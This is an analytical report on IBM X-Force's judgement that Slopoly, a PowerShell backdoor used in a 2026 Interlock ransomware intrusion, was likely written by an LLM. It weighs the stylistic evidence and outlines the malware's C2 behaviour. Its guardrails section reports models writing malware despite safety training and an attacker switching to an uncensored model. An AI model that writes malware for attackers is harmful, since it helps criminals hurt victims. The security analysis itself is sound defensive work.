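# How IBM X-Force judged the Slopoly malware to be likely AI-generated

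## The ransomware attack and X-Force's claim

Slopoly is malware that attackers ran on an organisation's server during a ransomware attack in early 2026. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attackers can demand money for the key. X-Force, IBM's threat-intelligence team, found Slopoly while working on the attack and named it. On 12 March 2026 the team published an analysis, *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks*, by Golo Mühr, a reverse engineer, someone who takes programs apart to find out how they work. Mühr called the malware "likely AI-generated", meaning that X-Force thought a large language model (LLM) had probably written it. An LLM is an AI system trained on text and code that can write programs on request.

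The strength of the claim varies between passages. Mühr introduces Slopoly as "likely AI-generated" and later writes that analysis of the script "strongly suggests" an LLM developed it, but also offers it as an example of "AI-generated malware" with no qualifier. The Hacker News' *Ransomware Attacks* (2026), an early news account, calls Slopoly "suspected" AI-generated malware in its first sentence and includes it in a list of "AI-assisted" malware near the end. AI-generated code is mostly a model's work, whereas a person writes AI-assisted code with some help from a model. The claim to test is X-Force's considered position that Slopoly was probably AI-generated.

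### What Slopoly is

Slopoly is a script for PowerShell, the command-line tool and scripting language built into Windows. A script is a program stored as readable text, so anyone who finds the file can read the author's comments (notes for human readers, which the computer ignores) and the names the author gave to each part. Many other programs reach a computer in compiled form, after a compiler has translated the author's text into machine instructions and discarded the comments and usually many of the names. The Interlock ransomware that the attackers also used was a compiled Windows program. This difference matters for X-Force's claim because readable text gives analysts much more evidence about who wrote a program. Mühr likewise notes that scripts like Slopoly may still contain obvious giveaways and that compiled malware is a far harder problem.

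Slopoly is a backdoor, malware that gives an attacker continuing access to a computer. It communicates with a command-and-control (C2) server, an attacker-controlled machine that sends commands to infected computers and receives the results. Slopoly first collects the computer's name and public internet address, the user's name, and whether the script is running with elevated rights. It sends this information to the C2 server as a "heartbeat" every 30 seconds and checks for a new command every 50 seconds. It runs each command through the Windows command prompt and returns the output.

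Mühr rates Slopoly as technically "mediocre at best", though it works. Agnes Ramos-Beauchamp, another reverse engineer at X-Force, told IT Brew (2026) that even a simple PowerShell backdoor lets an attacker run commands remotely, download more malware, steal data and move to other machines on the network.

X-Force thinks the attackers produced the script with a builder, a program that generates copies of malware, each with its own settings. The script contained a timestamp and fixed values of the kind a builder fills in, including a session ID, the address of the C2 server and the intervals between messages. X-Force treats the script, which is the client on the infected machine, as one component of a larger C2 framework that would also include the server and the builder.

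### The intrusion

Mühr does not name the victim or date the individual steps of the attack, but does set out their order.

The attack began with ClickFix, a trick that gets people to infect their own computers. A web page displays what looks like a CAPTCHA and places a malicious PowerShell command on the visitor's clipboard. It then tells the visitor to press Windows+R, which opens the Run box, then Ctrl+V and Enter. These keystrokes run the attackers' command, while the visitor thinks they complete the CAPTCHA.

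In this case the command installed NodeSnake, a backdoor that can download and run further programs, run single commands and set itself to survive a restart. A more capable backdoor, InterlockRAT, followed. RAT stands for remote access trojan, which AWS's *Amazon threat intelligence teams identify Interlock ransomware campaign targeting enterprise firewalls* likens to unauthorised remote-desktop software. InterlockRAT gives attackers a live command line on the infected machine and lets them route their own traffic through it.

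The attackers then also brought in ordinary tools, including Advanced IP Scanner, a network-scanning program, and AzCopy, which copies files to Microsoft's Azure cloud storage. *#StopRansomware* (2025), a joint advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and two other bodies, cites reports of Interlock attackers using AzCopy to upload stolen data.

The attackers deployed Slopoly late in the intrusion, using a backdoor they already had. They placed it in a folder whose path resembles a Windows system location and created a scheduled task called "Runtime Broker" to keep it running. It gave them access to the server for more than a week. The attack probably did not depend on Slopoly, because NodeSnake and InterlockRAT already let the attackers run commands and read the results, as Slopoly did.

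The final piece was the Interlock ransomware, packed inside a loader called JunkFiction, which unpacks and starts it. Interlock encrypts each file with a separate key, then encrypts that key with a public key whose private counterpart only the attackers hold. It leaves a ransom note in every folder where it encrypts files.

### The group behind the attack

X-Force tracks the attackers under its own label, Hive0163. Establishing which group carried out an attack is slow, and Infosecurity Europe explains that several security companies use temporary codenames so that they can publish on a cluster of intrusions before fully disclosing who is behind it. X-Force describes Hive0163 as several shifting subgroups rather than a single tight gang. They have access to private malware and ransomware, which members probably wrote at least in part. X-Force also suspects ties to former developers from ITG23,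 its name for the Conti and Trickbot crime group (Mühr and Fasulo, *Hive0137 and AI-supplemented malware distribution*).

Most other organisations call the attackers Interlock, after the ransomware. CISA and its partners date the first sightings to late September 2024 and say the group uses double extortion, stealing data before encrypting it and then threatening to publish it. The Record's *Interlock ransomware gang exploited Cisco firewall zero-day weeks before disclosure* links the gang to a damaging attack on the city of St. Paul in 2025, and Infosecurity Magazine's *US Government Warns of Wide-Ranging Interlock Attacks* lists the healthcare provider Kettering Health among that year's victims. Health-ISAC, a body through which healthcare organisations share information on cyber threats, counts 51 attacks by July 2025 in its *Threat Actor Profile* (2026) and still lists the group as active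 in August 2026.

The attackers were technically capable. Amazon's researchers found that Interlock had been exploiting a critical flaw in Cisco's firewall-management software since 26 January 2026, more than a month before Cisco disclosed it. The group was deploying Slopoly, a mediocre script, in roughly those same weeks.

### Who used Slopoly, and who wrote it

The machine-written summary in OECD's *AI-Generated Slopoly Malware Used in Hive0163 Ransomware Attacks* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, describes Hive0163 as deploying AI-generated malware. This wording presents two claims as though they were equally well established, that Hive0163 used the malware and that a model wrote it, but they rest on different evidence. The second claim is an authorship assessment, a judgement about whether a person or a model wrote the malware.

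X-Force attributed the attack to Hive0163 based on evidence from the intrusion. Slopoly was delivered by one of two backdoors, NodeSnake and InterlockRAT, from a framework that X-Force had seen Hive0163 use heavily. Interlock ransomware was also found in the same incident. CISA and its partners had already listed NodeSnake and Interlock RAT among the Interlock attackers' tools in July 2025. Many ransomware developers rent their software to other criminals, which makes its presence on a network weaker evidence of who broke in, but Health-ISAC describes Interlock as a closed group. The attribution is therefore fairly solid, although Hive0163 reportedly buys access from brokers and is a cluster of subgroups rather than a named person.

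That reasoning does not depend on Slopoly's text. It would hold even if the attackers had typed the script by hand, bought it or copied it. Amazon's team similarly tied the Cisco attacks to Interlock through the ransom note, the negotiation website and the identifier that the note gave to the victim. The team also estimated, with 75–80% confidence, that the attackers work in the UTC+3 time zone, based on the hours when they were active. Such evidence can reveal a good deal about who is behind an attack, but it does not show whether any of them used a chatbot.

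X-Force based its judgment that Slopoly was likely AI-generated on the script's comments, names and error handling. This evidence is stylistic, and its strength does not depend on the script having been found in a ransomware attack. The group's record adds little support. Its framework already included a PowerShell version, and Health-ISAC describes a basic PowerShell backdoor in the group's earliest intrusions, in 2024, so the group could plausibly have produced a new one without an LLM.

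### What X-Force had, and what it lacked

| Evidence | Did X-Force have it? | Bearing on who or what wrote Slopoly |
|---|---|---|
| The client script | Yes, from the infected server | The whole basis of the authorship assessment |
| The C2 server's login page | Only an image, credited to a user of the social network X | Slight: it shows a page, without the code behind it |
| The other malware in the attack | Yes | None directly; it identifies the group |
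| The builder | No | Would show which parts of the script were fixed and which it filled in |
| The commands the attackers ran through Slopoly | No | None; they would show what the attackers used it for |
| Development records, such as prompts, plans or chat logs | The report cites none | Would show directly how the code came about |

The missing builder matters most. Mühr thinks it may give each copy of Slopoly different, randomly chosen settings and function names. Names are part of the stylistic evidence, so it would help to know which ones the author chose. This is probably a small problem for descriptive names, since a randomiser would hardly produce those. The scope of the claim is a larger problem. The heading over Mühr's analysis calls Slopoly "a likely LLM-generated C2 framework", but X-Force could read only the client. Extending the judgement to the builder and the server assumes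 that whoever wrote the client also wrote them, and in the same way, which may well be true but is not tested in the report.

Slopoly kept a detailed log file on the machine, but X-Force recovered none of the commands that the attackers ran during their week or more of access. Nobody outside the group can therefore tell how much harm came through Slopoly and how much through the older backdoors. The missing commands have no bearing on whether AI wrote Slopoly, but they limit what anyone can conclude about how useful it was to the attackers.

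Outside analysts have somewhat less evidence than X-Force had. IBM published a redacted excerpt of the code and uploaded a redacted copy of the script to VirusTotal, a service where researchers scan and share suspicious files. Analysts can check X-Force's reading against that copy, except where it is redacted. The C2 server's domain was no longer active when the report came out.

X-Force was working from a single script, but investigators occasionally get much more. In the Cisco case, the attackers had misconfigured one of their servers, and Amazon's researchers found on it what AWS calls the group's complete operational toolkit: backdoors in two programming languages, a script for surveying victims' networks, and another for setting up relay servers that wipe their logs every five minutes. Even these were finished tools, which contain no record of how they were made.

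## The code features X-Force cited

Slopoly sends heartbeats, runs the attackers' commands, and writes a detailed log file, persistence.log, which rolls over at 1 MB. Backdoors worked in much this way long before LLMs existed, so these functions don't indicate whether an LLM wrote the script.

In IBM's report, Mühr lists extensive comments, logging, error handling and accurately named variables as similarities between Slopoly and typical AI-generated software. Mühr also cites an unused function for jitter, random variation in the timing of messages. The comments describe the script as a "Polymorphic C2 Persistence Client" although it cannot change its own code, which Mühr calls "another strong indicator".

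Mühr's paragraph gives no counts, such as the script's length or the share of it that is comments, and does not compare the script with any known to be written by a person. Each feature's value as evidence therefore depends on how often models produce it and how often malware writers do.

### Comments

LLMs comment their code heavily unless told not to. Rashidi (2026), in *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance*, gave 31 programming tasks to nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and collected human answers to the same kinds of task from the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. The ratio of comments to code averaged 0.17 for the models and 0.054 for people. One likely reason is that chatbots usually explain their work to the person who asked for it.

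Comments in a readable script help investigators, so malware writers have a motive to leave them out. Vouvoutsis, Patsakis and Casino (2026), in *Exploring the connection between coding habits and cognitive styles in malware developers*, studied the leaked source code of 658 malware projects. The median project they measured had 13% comments, against 26–29% in three sets of harmless open-source software. They suggest that attackers leave out comments to avoid helping analysts, or other criminals who might take over the code.

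So far this favours X-Force, since heavy commenting looks normal for a model and unusual for a criminal. The averages support X-Force less, because *The MalSource Dataset* (2018) found about as many comments in human-written malware, from before LLMs could plausibly have written it, as Rashidi found in the models' code.

| Code measured | Study | Comments relative to code |
|---|---|---|
| Human answers on Stack Overflow | Rashidi | mean 5.4% |
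| Answers from nine LLMs | Rashidi | mean 17% |
| Malware collected by 2018 | *The MalSource Dataset* | mean 17.2%, median 10.7% |
| Leaked malware | Vouvoutsis and colleagues | mean 21%, median 13% |
| Open-source security tools | Vouvoutsis and colleagues | mean 42%, median 29% |

These figures are only roughly comparable, because the researchers counted in different ways and mostly in languages other than PowerShell. They still show that well-commented malware is not extraordinary. Commenting also varies widely between malware authors. OmegaRAT, from 2014, had 139 lines of comments for every 100 lines of code. The MalSource researchers saw no noticeable difference in commenting between malware and nine ordinary open-source projects, whereas Vouvoutsis and colleagues found a gap.

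Leaked source code also differs from what X-Force saw, because it comes from a programmer's own machine and X-Force saw what the attackers put on a victim's server. Comments appear there only if the author wrote them and nobody removed them afterwards, by hand or through the builder. Leaving them in was careless, but a person who wrote the script could be as careless as one who pasted it from a chatbot.

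The kind of comments in Slopoly would be more informative than the number. *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026) compared hard-to-read code written by people and by models. Missing comments were among the most common faults in the human code, while the models' code often had redundant comments, which repeat what the code already makes plain. A comment reading "create the log file" above a line that creates the log file would fit the models' pattern much better than a note on why the script waits 50 seconds for one task and 30 for another. Mühr calls Slopoly's comments "extensive" but doesn't describe them further.

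Prompts also affect whether a model writes comments. For *MultiAIGCD* (2025), a dataset for testing AI detectors, researchers told models to omit comments, and the models mostly did. The human programs in the dataset had a median of one comment line, though some had far more. A script without comments could therefore still have been written by a model. Researchers at Check Point, another security company, hold that comments alone are not enough to show that a model wrote a script.

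### Logging

An attacker would not normally want to leave a log on the victim's machine. Schneier (2017), in *The CIA's "Development Tradecraft DOs and DON'Ts"*, reproduced leaked rules instructing the agency's malware developers to strip all debugging output from a finished tool, avoid writing to disk unnecessarily and encrypt anything the tool does write. The CIA wrote the rules mainly for compiled tools, and criminals are often less careful than spies, but the same reasoning applies to anyone who wants to avoid leaving evidence.

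Whether models log more than people depends on the setting. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) compared 4,550 sets of changes that AI coding agents submitted to open-source projects with 3,276 that people submitted. In 58.4% of the projects, the agents changed logging less often than people did. Where both added log entries, the agents added 30% more per 1,000 lines of code. The paper also cites an earlier evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-4o tended to put redundant log entries at the start or end of functions. Both findings come from work on existing software rather than small scripts written from scratch, so they support X-Force only loosely.

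A human developer who was still testing the tool would also want a log, because it is the easiest way to find out what went wrong on a remote machine. X-Force suspects that the attackers were testing Slopoly during a real attack. The 1 MB limit does not help decide between the two explanations. The CIA's rules recommend a configurable size limit for output files, so an experienced malware writer might include one, but a model might also do so because log files in ordinary software often have them.

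### Error handling

Error handling is code that specifies what a program does when something fails, such as when the C2 server does not respond. Rashidi found it almost four times as often in the models' samples (31%) as in the human ones (8%), but more than two thirds of the models' samples had none.

Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of human code. Rashidi asked the models for a single complete solution, whereas people on Stack Overflow tend to post fragments that assume the reader has the rest of the program. A complete program needs error handling more than a fragment does. Slopoly was complete and had to keep contacting a server for more than a week, so any author, human or AI, would have had a practical reason to stop a brief network fault from ending the attackers' access.

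Malware writers also have little reason to avoid good error handling, which makes it the weakest sign of AI on X-Force's list. It prevents crash files and on-screen error messages, which the CIA's rules warn against because they could alert the user or an administrator.

How the script handles errors might be more revealing. Vouvoutsis and colleagues reproduce code from the Dendroid malware that catches two kinds of network error and does nothing about either. Mühr does not say whether Slopoly does the same or records a full explanation of each error in its log and carries on, though its detailed log suggests the latter.

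### Variable names

A variable is a named container for a value, and an accurate name describes that value, such as "heartbeatInterval" rather than "x" or "temp2". *code_transformed* (2025) found that most LLMs avoid single-letter names and names ending in a digit. It also found that such names were becoming steadily rarer in projects on GitHub, a large public host for code, and suggests that people may be picking up the models' style. If so, accurate names will become weaker evidence over time that an LLM wrote the code.

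Programming courses also teach students to use descriptive names. PowerShell encourages them, since its built-in commands are named with whole words, such as Get-Process and Start-Sleep. A person who learned the language from Microsoft's examples could easily write variable names that X-Force would call accurate.

Criminals have a reason to avoid plain names, which show an investigator what the code does. The CIA's rules tell developers to keep "dirty words" such as hacker terms out of their tools. Slopoly's author used such terms even in the messages to the server, which label the infected computer "bot" and its address "bot_ip". Like the comments, these labels show that the author was not trying to hide much.

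*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) suggests a more specific test. It used simple statistical models that predict the next item in a piece of code. Models trained on human code predicted LLM code fairly well, but models trained on LLM code did much worse on human code. The LLMs used a more templated vocabulary, which made their code easier to predict. Evidence that Slopoly's names came from that narrow vocabulary would count for more than X-Force's evidence, which is only that the names were accurate.

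### Why these four features overlap

A tidy programmer writing the part of Slopoly that contacts the server would put a comment above it, give the variables sensible names, add code to catch a failed connection and log the failure. All of this follows from the habit of writing code that somebody else can read and maintain.

The same lines of code often do both logging and error handling. Ouatiti and colleagues cite a study of large Microsoft systems in which log entries typically appeared where the code dealt with errors. An entry reading "Could not reach server, retrying" belongs to both the logging and the error handling, and it helps a reader understand the code much as a comment would.

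*Show and Tell* (2025) reviews studies that report differences between human and LLM code in all of these areas, including length, documentation, naming and robustness (how well the code copes with faults). Those findings are a fair reason to associate neat, fully documented code with LLMs, but not to count each neat feature as separate evidence. Rashidi's results suggest the features have a common cause, since the models wrote whole programs and the people mostly wrote fragments. A classifier built on this difference distinguished human from model code with 93% accuracy, against 78% for always guessing "model". It relied most on the size of the code sample, the presence of functions and the number of imported modules.

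A tidy human programmer would have produced the same kinds of comments, names, error handling and log that X-Force found in Slopoly. These features tend to occur together whoever writes the code, so once an analyst has seen the extensive comments, each of the others can raise confidence in AI authorship only a little. Treating them as independent evidence would badly overstate the case.

Whether a model's code looks long also depends on whether an analyst compares it with forum answers or finished projects. Rashidi's models wrote 1,801 characters on average, about three times the 552 written by people on Stack Overflow. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, by contrast, the LLMs' functions had roughly half as many lines as the human ones, and in *MultiAIGCD* the human programs also tended to be longer.

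The right comparison for Slopoly would be PowerShell backdoors written by humans, ideally by the people behind Slopoly. Symantec had similar evidence in *How AI Revived a Stalled Attack on a U.S. Retailer* (2026), where the attacker mistyped commands one day and used long, error-free scripts the next. X-Force knew of an older PowerShell backdoor in Hive0163's framework, but Mühr does not compare its style with Slopoly's.

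### The unused Jitter function

A backdoor that contacts its server at exact intervals is easy to spot, because people and ordinary programs seldom produce such regular traffic. Jitter hides the pattern by varying the intervals at random. With 20% jitter, for example, a 30-second heartbeat would come 24 to 36 seconds after the last one. The CIA's rules recommend jitter. Slopoly included a jitter function but never used it, so its messages kept to a fixed schedule.

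Mühr writes that this "may have been the result of iterative LLM-assisted development". For example, somebody might ask a chatbot for a backdoor, then for jitter, then for some other change. The model could add the jitter function at one step and leave out the line that calls it when rewriting the main loop at a later step. The script would still run, so a user who did not read the code carefully would not notice. A model could also add the function without being asked and never call it.

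People leave unused code behind as well. In the malware that Vouvoutsis and colleagues examined, automated tools flagged 3,454 instances of dead code, which never runs or has no effect, and 4,025 cases where the code stored a value but never used it. Dead code made up 3.5% of the problems the tools found in malware and 5.8% of those in harmless software, so it isn't specific to malware. The readability study found redundant variables in LLM code too. X-Force would need a figure for how often models leave a whole function unused compared with people, but its report doesn't give one.

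The unused jitter function could also have an ordinary explanation. The author might have planned to add jitter but deployed the script before finishing it. Jitter might be an option in the builder that the attackers switched off for this copy. Or the author might have copied the function from another program along with parts that Slopoly did need. Malware writers often copy code. The MalSource researchers found 37 shared passages, averaging 57 lines, in the banking trojans Zeus and Kins.

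Tidiness could explain the comments and names, but not the unused Jitter function, which a careful programmer would more likely have called or deleted. The function therefore adds something new to X-Force's case, but only a little, because programmers so often leave work unfinished.

### The "polymorphic" label

Polymorphic malware changes its code to evade security software that looks for known patterns. Mühr points out that Slopoly cannot modify its own code while it runs and has no advanced techniques, and regards exaggerations like the "polymorphic" label as typical of AI-generated software.

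A model asked for a polymorphic C2 client with persistence could easily produce the mismatch by repeating those words in an opening comment and then writing a plain backdoor. Boastful labels have appeared elsewhere, as in the script titled "100% Working AD Information Gathering Script - FULLY FIXED" in SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026). But Mühr cites no measurement of how often models or criminals exaggerate in comments.

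The "polymorphic" label may still be accurate, because some analysts use the word more loosely than Mühr, who tests whether the script can rewrite itself while running. ANY.RUN, a malware-analysis company, describes a builder for another backdoor, Banana RAT, as making "polymorphic payload variants on demand". In that sense, the builder produces the variation, and each copy can stay the same once it is on a victim's machine. Mühr notes that malware builders commonly vary their copies, but X-Force could not find out whether Slopoly's builder did without the builder itself or a second copy of the script.

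The copy that X-Force found gives some reason to doubt even the looser reading of "polymorphic". The Banana RAT builder disguises text in several layers, whereas Slopoly arrived with its comments intact, including the phrase "Polymorphic C2 Persistence Client". Unless the builder changed that phrase, security software could search for it in every copy. A builder that altered only settings and a few names would be polymorphic only in a weak sense. The label is probably an exaggeration, though perhaps a smaller one than Mühr suggests.

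A human could also have exaggerated by calling Slopoly polymorphic. A criminal selling a backdoor has good reason to do so, and Hive0163 could have bought Slopoly from one. The author might also have written the label as a plan for features that were never added, or copied it from a more capable program. One objection is that a comment announcing a "C2 Persistence Client" reveals the script's purpose to anyone who opens it, and most sellers could boast in an advertisement instead. This objection carries limited weight, since the same author also left the revealing word "bot" in the network messages.

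The label is still X-Force's best single piece of evidence. Error handling helps a backdoor work and accurate names help its author, but claiming a feature that the script lacks does neither. The label also fits with the unused Jitter function, since in both cases the script names a technique for avoiding detection but does not carry it out. One might expect this if someone gave a model a list of impressive features and did not check the result. However, an unfinished human project would leave the same two traces, so they are not fully independent either.

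X-Force's evidence is more persuasive when these oversights are considered together with the tidy comments and names. A careful programmer would be less likely to leave Jitter unused and the label wrong, and a careless criminal would be less likely to document the script so thoroughly. A model working for an inattentive user would explain both. Mühr does not make this argument explicitly, but it is stronger than adding up the features.

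The strongest alternative to AI generation is that somebody copied neat code from a public security tool, changed the parts they needed and wrote a grand title at the top. Vouvoutsis and colleagues found more comments in the open-source security tools they measured than in the malware they measured, so a backdoor assembled from such tools could easily look well documented. Mühr does not report searching public code for matching passages.

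### What outsiders can check

IBM gave a SHA-256 hash, a string of characters that identifies one exact file, for the redacted copy on VirusTotal. Changing even one character of a file changes its hash, so searching for this one would find IBM's redacted upload but not the original on another victim's network.

Researchers with access to the redacted copy could count the comments and judge whether they are redundant, confirm that nothing calls the Jitter function, and search for the same passages in public code that predates capable LLMs. A long match would considerably weaken X-Force's conclusion.

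Nobody appears to have published such a check. Web searches for the hash, the C2 server's domain and the phrase "Polymorphic C2 Persistence Client" turn up no independent analysis of the sample, though they might miss notes that users left on VirusTotal. The Hacker News repeats Mühr's list of features without testing it. Ramos-Beauchamp, Mühr's colleague at X-Force, gave IT Brew no further evidence about who wrote the script.

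## What X-Force inferred about the model and the attackers

Mühr also concluded that any guardrails the model had (training and filters meant to make it refuse harmful requests) failed to stop it from writing Slopoly. Mühr further concluded that the model was probably one of the less advanced ones, that AI saved the attackers time, and that they were trying the malware out on a real victim.

The conclusion about a trial could still hold if a person wrote the script. The other three assume that a model wrote it, so none of them can be more probable than AI authorship. For example, if an analyst thought AI authorship was 80% likely, and that a script written by AI had a 70% chance of coming from a less advanced model, the probability that a less advanced model wrote the script would be 56%.

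### Guardrails

In IBM's report, Mühr argues that the variable names indicate that "the model intended to design the script for a malicious purpose", and so "any model guardrails, if present, were successfully circumvented". Slopoly's functions alone would not show malicious intent, because legitimate remote-management software also reports details of a computer to a server and runs the commands it gets back. Mühr does not list the revealing variables, though the script's messages contain similar labels, such as "bot".

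The argument assumes that the model chose the names. A person could have changed them afterwards, and the builder may have filled in some function names. The labels in the messages had to match what the C2 server expected, so whoever designed the server may have chosen them.

The argument also depends on the model having had guardrails. Mühr expects most criminals to rely on free, anonymous AI services or on models they host themselves, and a self-hosted model may have no working guardrails. The words "if present" allow for this, but the remaining claim is true almost by definition, because guardrails against writing malware have failed if the model writes it anyway. "Circumvented" also implies that somebody had to get round them.

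Researchers at Talos, Cisco's threat-intelligence team, had better evidence on this question. From attackers' own machines, they collected prompt logs, which record what users asked AI tools to do. Biasini (2026) reports in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* that guardrails gave little protection on any of the models or platforms involved. One attacker gave up on a censored model and switched to an uncensored one, which completed the task. The resulting code in such a case could look much like Slopoly, with an openly malicious purpose and no sign of whether the model that wrote it had guardrails.

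Because guardrails often fail, as these logs show, the script's openly malicious names are weak evidence of whether a person or a model wrote it. If guardrails usually worked, the names would be a reason to think that a person did, which would count against X-Force's main claim.

### The "less advanced model"

Mühr writes that X-Force cannot tell which model produced Slopoly, but that the script's quality suggests "a less advanced model". This inference holds only if a more advanced model would have written a noticeably better script for the same user.

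A strong model given a one-line request for a simple backdoor might well return a simple backdoor. Biasini found that what attackers could do with AI depended largely on their skill. Unskilled users got working projects with limited functions and had little ability to improve them. Advanced users pushed the models to produce sophisticated code. Slopoly is a working script with an unused function and a title that overstates what it does, which fits an unskilled or inattentive user at least as well as a weak model.

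Anna Pham, an analyst at the security company Huntress, told IT Brew in March 2026 that generative AI could write scripts effectively, but that complex malware in languages such as Go and Rust still took a lot of tuning by the attacker. If so, a basic PowerShell backdoor is a poor test of a model, because a weak model and a strong one might both be able to write it. The limit Pham described may not have lasted long, given the sophisticated code that Talos was describing by August.

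A person may also have edited the script after the model wrote it. Deleting one line during testing could have left the Jitter function unused. Alternatively, the attackers may not have wanted a better script, since they already had two capable backdoors on the network.

X-Force could have tested whether a less advanced model was used by giving the same request to models of different strengths and comparing the results, but Mühr describes no such test. Even this comparison would have been only a rough guide without the original prompt. The "less advanced model" inference is therefore little more than a guess, and it is the weakest of the four conclusions.

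Agnes Ramos-Beauchamp, Mühr's colleague, told IT Brew that the mediocrity was "likely temporary". Ramos-Beauchamp expects scripts to become more sophisticated "as models improve and attackers become better at prompting them", which implies that quality depends on the prompt as well as the model. The improvements would include better evasion, more flexible settings and advanced obfuscation, which disguises code to make it hard to read.

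This is a forecast rather than a finding about Slopoly, but the Talos logs make it credible. Obfuscation commonly removes comments and scrambles names, so better AI-written scripts would contain less of the evidence that X-Force used to assess Slopoly's authorship.

### A test on a real victim

Mühr compares the use of Slopoly to a live-fire exercise, a military drill with real ammunition, because the attackers deployed it late in the intrusion and had several other backdoors in place. Mühr's confidence in this view is unclear. He writes in the report's summary that these facts "could indicate" a trial and in the main text that they "indicate" one, using "likely" both times. A few lines later, he treats the trial as evidence that major ransomware groups are willing to adopt AI.

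The same facts could also be explained by Slopoly being a spare backdoor. In the Cisco case, Amazon's researchers found that Interlock had installed ConnectWise ScreenConnect, a commercial remote-desktop program, alongside its own backdoors. AWS describes this as "buying insurance", because the attackers still have a way in if defenders find another. Slopoly would have worked well as this kind of backup. X-Force lists its C2 server separately from the group's other servers, so defenders who blocked only the others would have left Slopoly connected. Slopoly also kept the attackers' access open for more than a week.

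Slopoly's roughness is the best argument that the attackers were just trying it out. A group that wanted a reliable backup way into the network could have installed ScreenConnect, whose traffic blends in with ordinary administration, instead of an unfinished script that kept a detailed log on the victim's server.

X-Force's later research is also consistent with Hive0163 having been testing Slopoly. *Interlock and Rhysida within the ransomware ecosystem* describes the group as highly capable and its malware as mostly custom-made. It does not list Slopoly among the group's most common malware families, and a one-line description of the early-2026 attack mentions NodeSnake, InterlockRAT and the ransomware but not Slopoly. The group may have tried the script and dropped it, but these omissions are also consistent with it keeping Slopoly as a rarely used backup.

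The attackers could have had both aims. X-Force did not recover the commands they sent through Slopoly, which might have shown whether this was a test. A few harmless checks would suggest that it was, while a search for valuable files would not. The phrase "could indicate" is about as strong as the evidence allows. Evidence of a test would also not show whether AI wrote Slopoly, because criminals have just as much reason to test a backdoor that a person wrote.

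### Faster development

Mühr presents Slopoly as evidence that AI lets attackers build malware "in a fraction of the time it used to take", but IBM's report gives no development times. Measuring the time saved would require knowing how long the developer spent on Slopoly and how long the same person would have needed without a model. X-Force knew neither, and nobody else appears to have measured the difference.

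A model plausibly saved the attackers some time, because it can write a script of this kind in minutes. The saving may have been small, though, because Hive0163's framework already included a PowerShell version that a developer could have adapted. The server and the builder, which X-Force could not examine, may also have taken more work than the client.

Mühr cites support from Unit 42, the threat-research and incident-response team at the security company Palo Alto Networks. The company's *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) covers more than 750 major incidents that the team handled in 2025. In one ransomware case, Unit 42 recovered scripts that the attackers had used to deploy malware, move through the network and impair security controls. Several features of the scripts were "consistent with AI-assisted development", including unusually thorough comments, templated variants and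 fallback logic (code that switches to another method when one fails).

The case resembles Slopoly but only weakly confirms X-Force's judgment, because Unit 42 relied on the same kind of stylistic evidence. If thorough comments are a poor sign of AI, both assessments are weaker. "Consistent with" is also a weaker claim than "likely", since the same features could come from a careful human programmer.

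Unit 42 measured the speed of attacks, not of programming. The fastest quarter of intrusions went from break-in to data theft within 72 minutes in 2025, down from 285 minutes in 2024. The underlying shift was smaller than this fourfold drop suggests. The share of incidents in which attackers stole data within an hour rose only from 19% to 22%, and the median time across all incidents was two days. If the figures for the two years are comparable, the share completed within 72 minutes rose by at most six percentage points.

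Palo Alto Networks presents the acceleration as a sign of AI's influence but does not separate AI from other possible causes, such as better-organised attackers or easier targets. Unit 42 also acknowledges that much of the attackers' use of AI happens on their own systems, which it cannot observe. It asserts that running ransomware at scale now takes less of an operator's time, but does not say how many hours are saved. Mühr endorses Unit 42's assessment and writes that AI cuts the time needed "to develop and execute an attack", but the published timings concern only execution.

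Unit 42's later piece, *AI, Automation and Attacks*, lists shorter development cycles among the ways attackers benefit from AI, but again gives no timings. In the same piece, Andy Piazza, who directs Unit 42's threat intelligence, says he sees no meaningful shift in attackers' capabilities.

McBroom (2026), in *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026*, analysed 405 malware samples with some connection to AI, from fake AI branding to code written by LLMs. Only 12 had appeared on computers running the company's endpoint-protection software. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate*, took this to mean that AI makes malware quicker to write but no more successful. The count suggests that most such malware never reaches a victim, which makes Slopoly unusual, but it doesn't measure how long the samples took to write.

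### How the claim changed in retelling

X-Force's central claim is that the malware used in one attack was "likely" AI-generated. SC Media's *AI-generated malware Slopoly used in Interlock ransomware attacks* states AI authorship as a fact in the headline and refers to several attacks, although the article's text says "believed to be". Security Affairs' *AI-assisted Slopoly malware powers Hive0163’s ransomware campaigns* also uses the plural in its headline and replaces "AI-generated" with "AI-assisted", which would give a person a larger part in the writing, but it later quotes X-Force's original wording.

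The news site teiss opened its story by writing that Hive0163 "likely used" AI-generated malware. This misplaces the uncertainty, because X-Force was unsure who or what wrote the code, not who used it.

The Hacker News kept the doubt about authorship and noted that the model was unknown, but it interpreted one piece of evidence differently. Mühr treats the "Polymorphic C2 Persistence Client" label as a strong indicator of AI, while The Hacker News takes it as a sign that the script belongs to a C2 framework. The article therefore cites the tidy comments and names as signs of AI but not the exaggerated label, which is more telling.

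Some accounts also linked Slopoly to data theft, which X-Force could not do without the missing commands. SC Media, summarising another outlet's story, wrote that Slopoly's access facilitated "significant data exfiltration", and the summary in the OECD's incident monitor describes Slopoly as enabling data theft.

The OECD entry also drops "likely" and refers to "attacks". The monitor distinguishes incidents from hazards, and it classes Slopoly as an incident because the use of an AI system "directly led to harm". That is true only if a model wrote the malware and the malware contributed to the damage. X-Force thought the first was probable but could say little about the second. The entry's summary and its reasoning are both machine-written. Any count of incidents in the database will include Slopoly without reflecting X-Force's uncertainty.

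Mühr does not call Slopoly the first malware of its kind and points to similar observations in ransomware cases that Unit 42 published in February, a month before the Slopoly report. A note from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, nevertheless attributes the claim of a "first" to X-Force. The report's title, which refers to a "Slopoly start" to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks, may have encouraged this misreading.

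## Other PowerShell scripts judged to be AI-written

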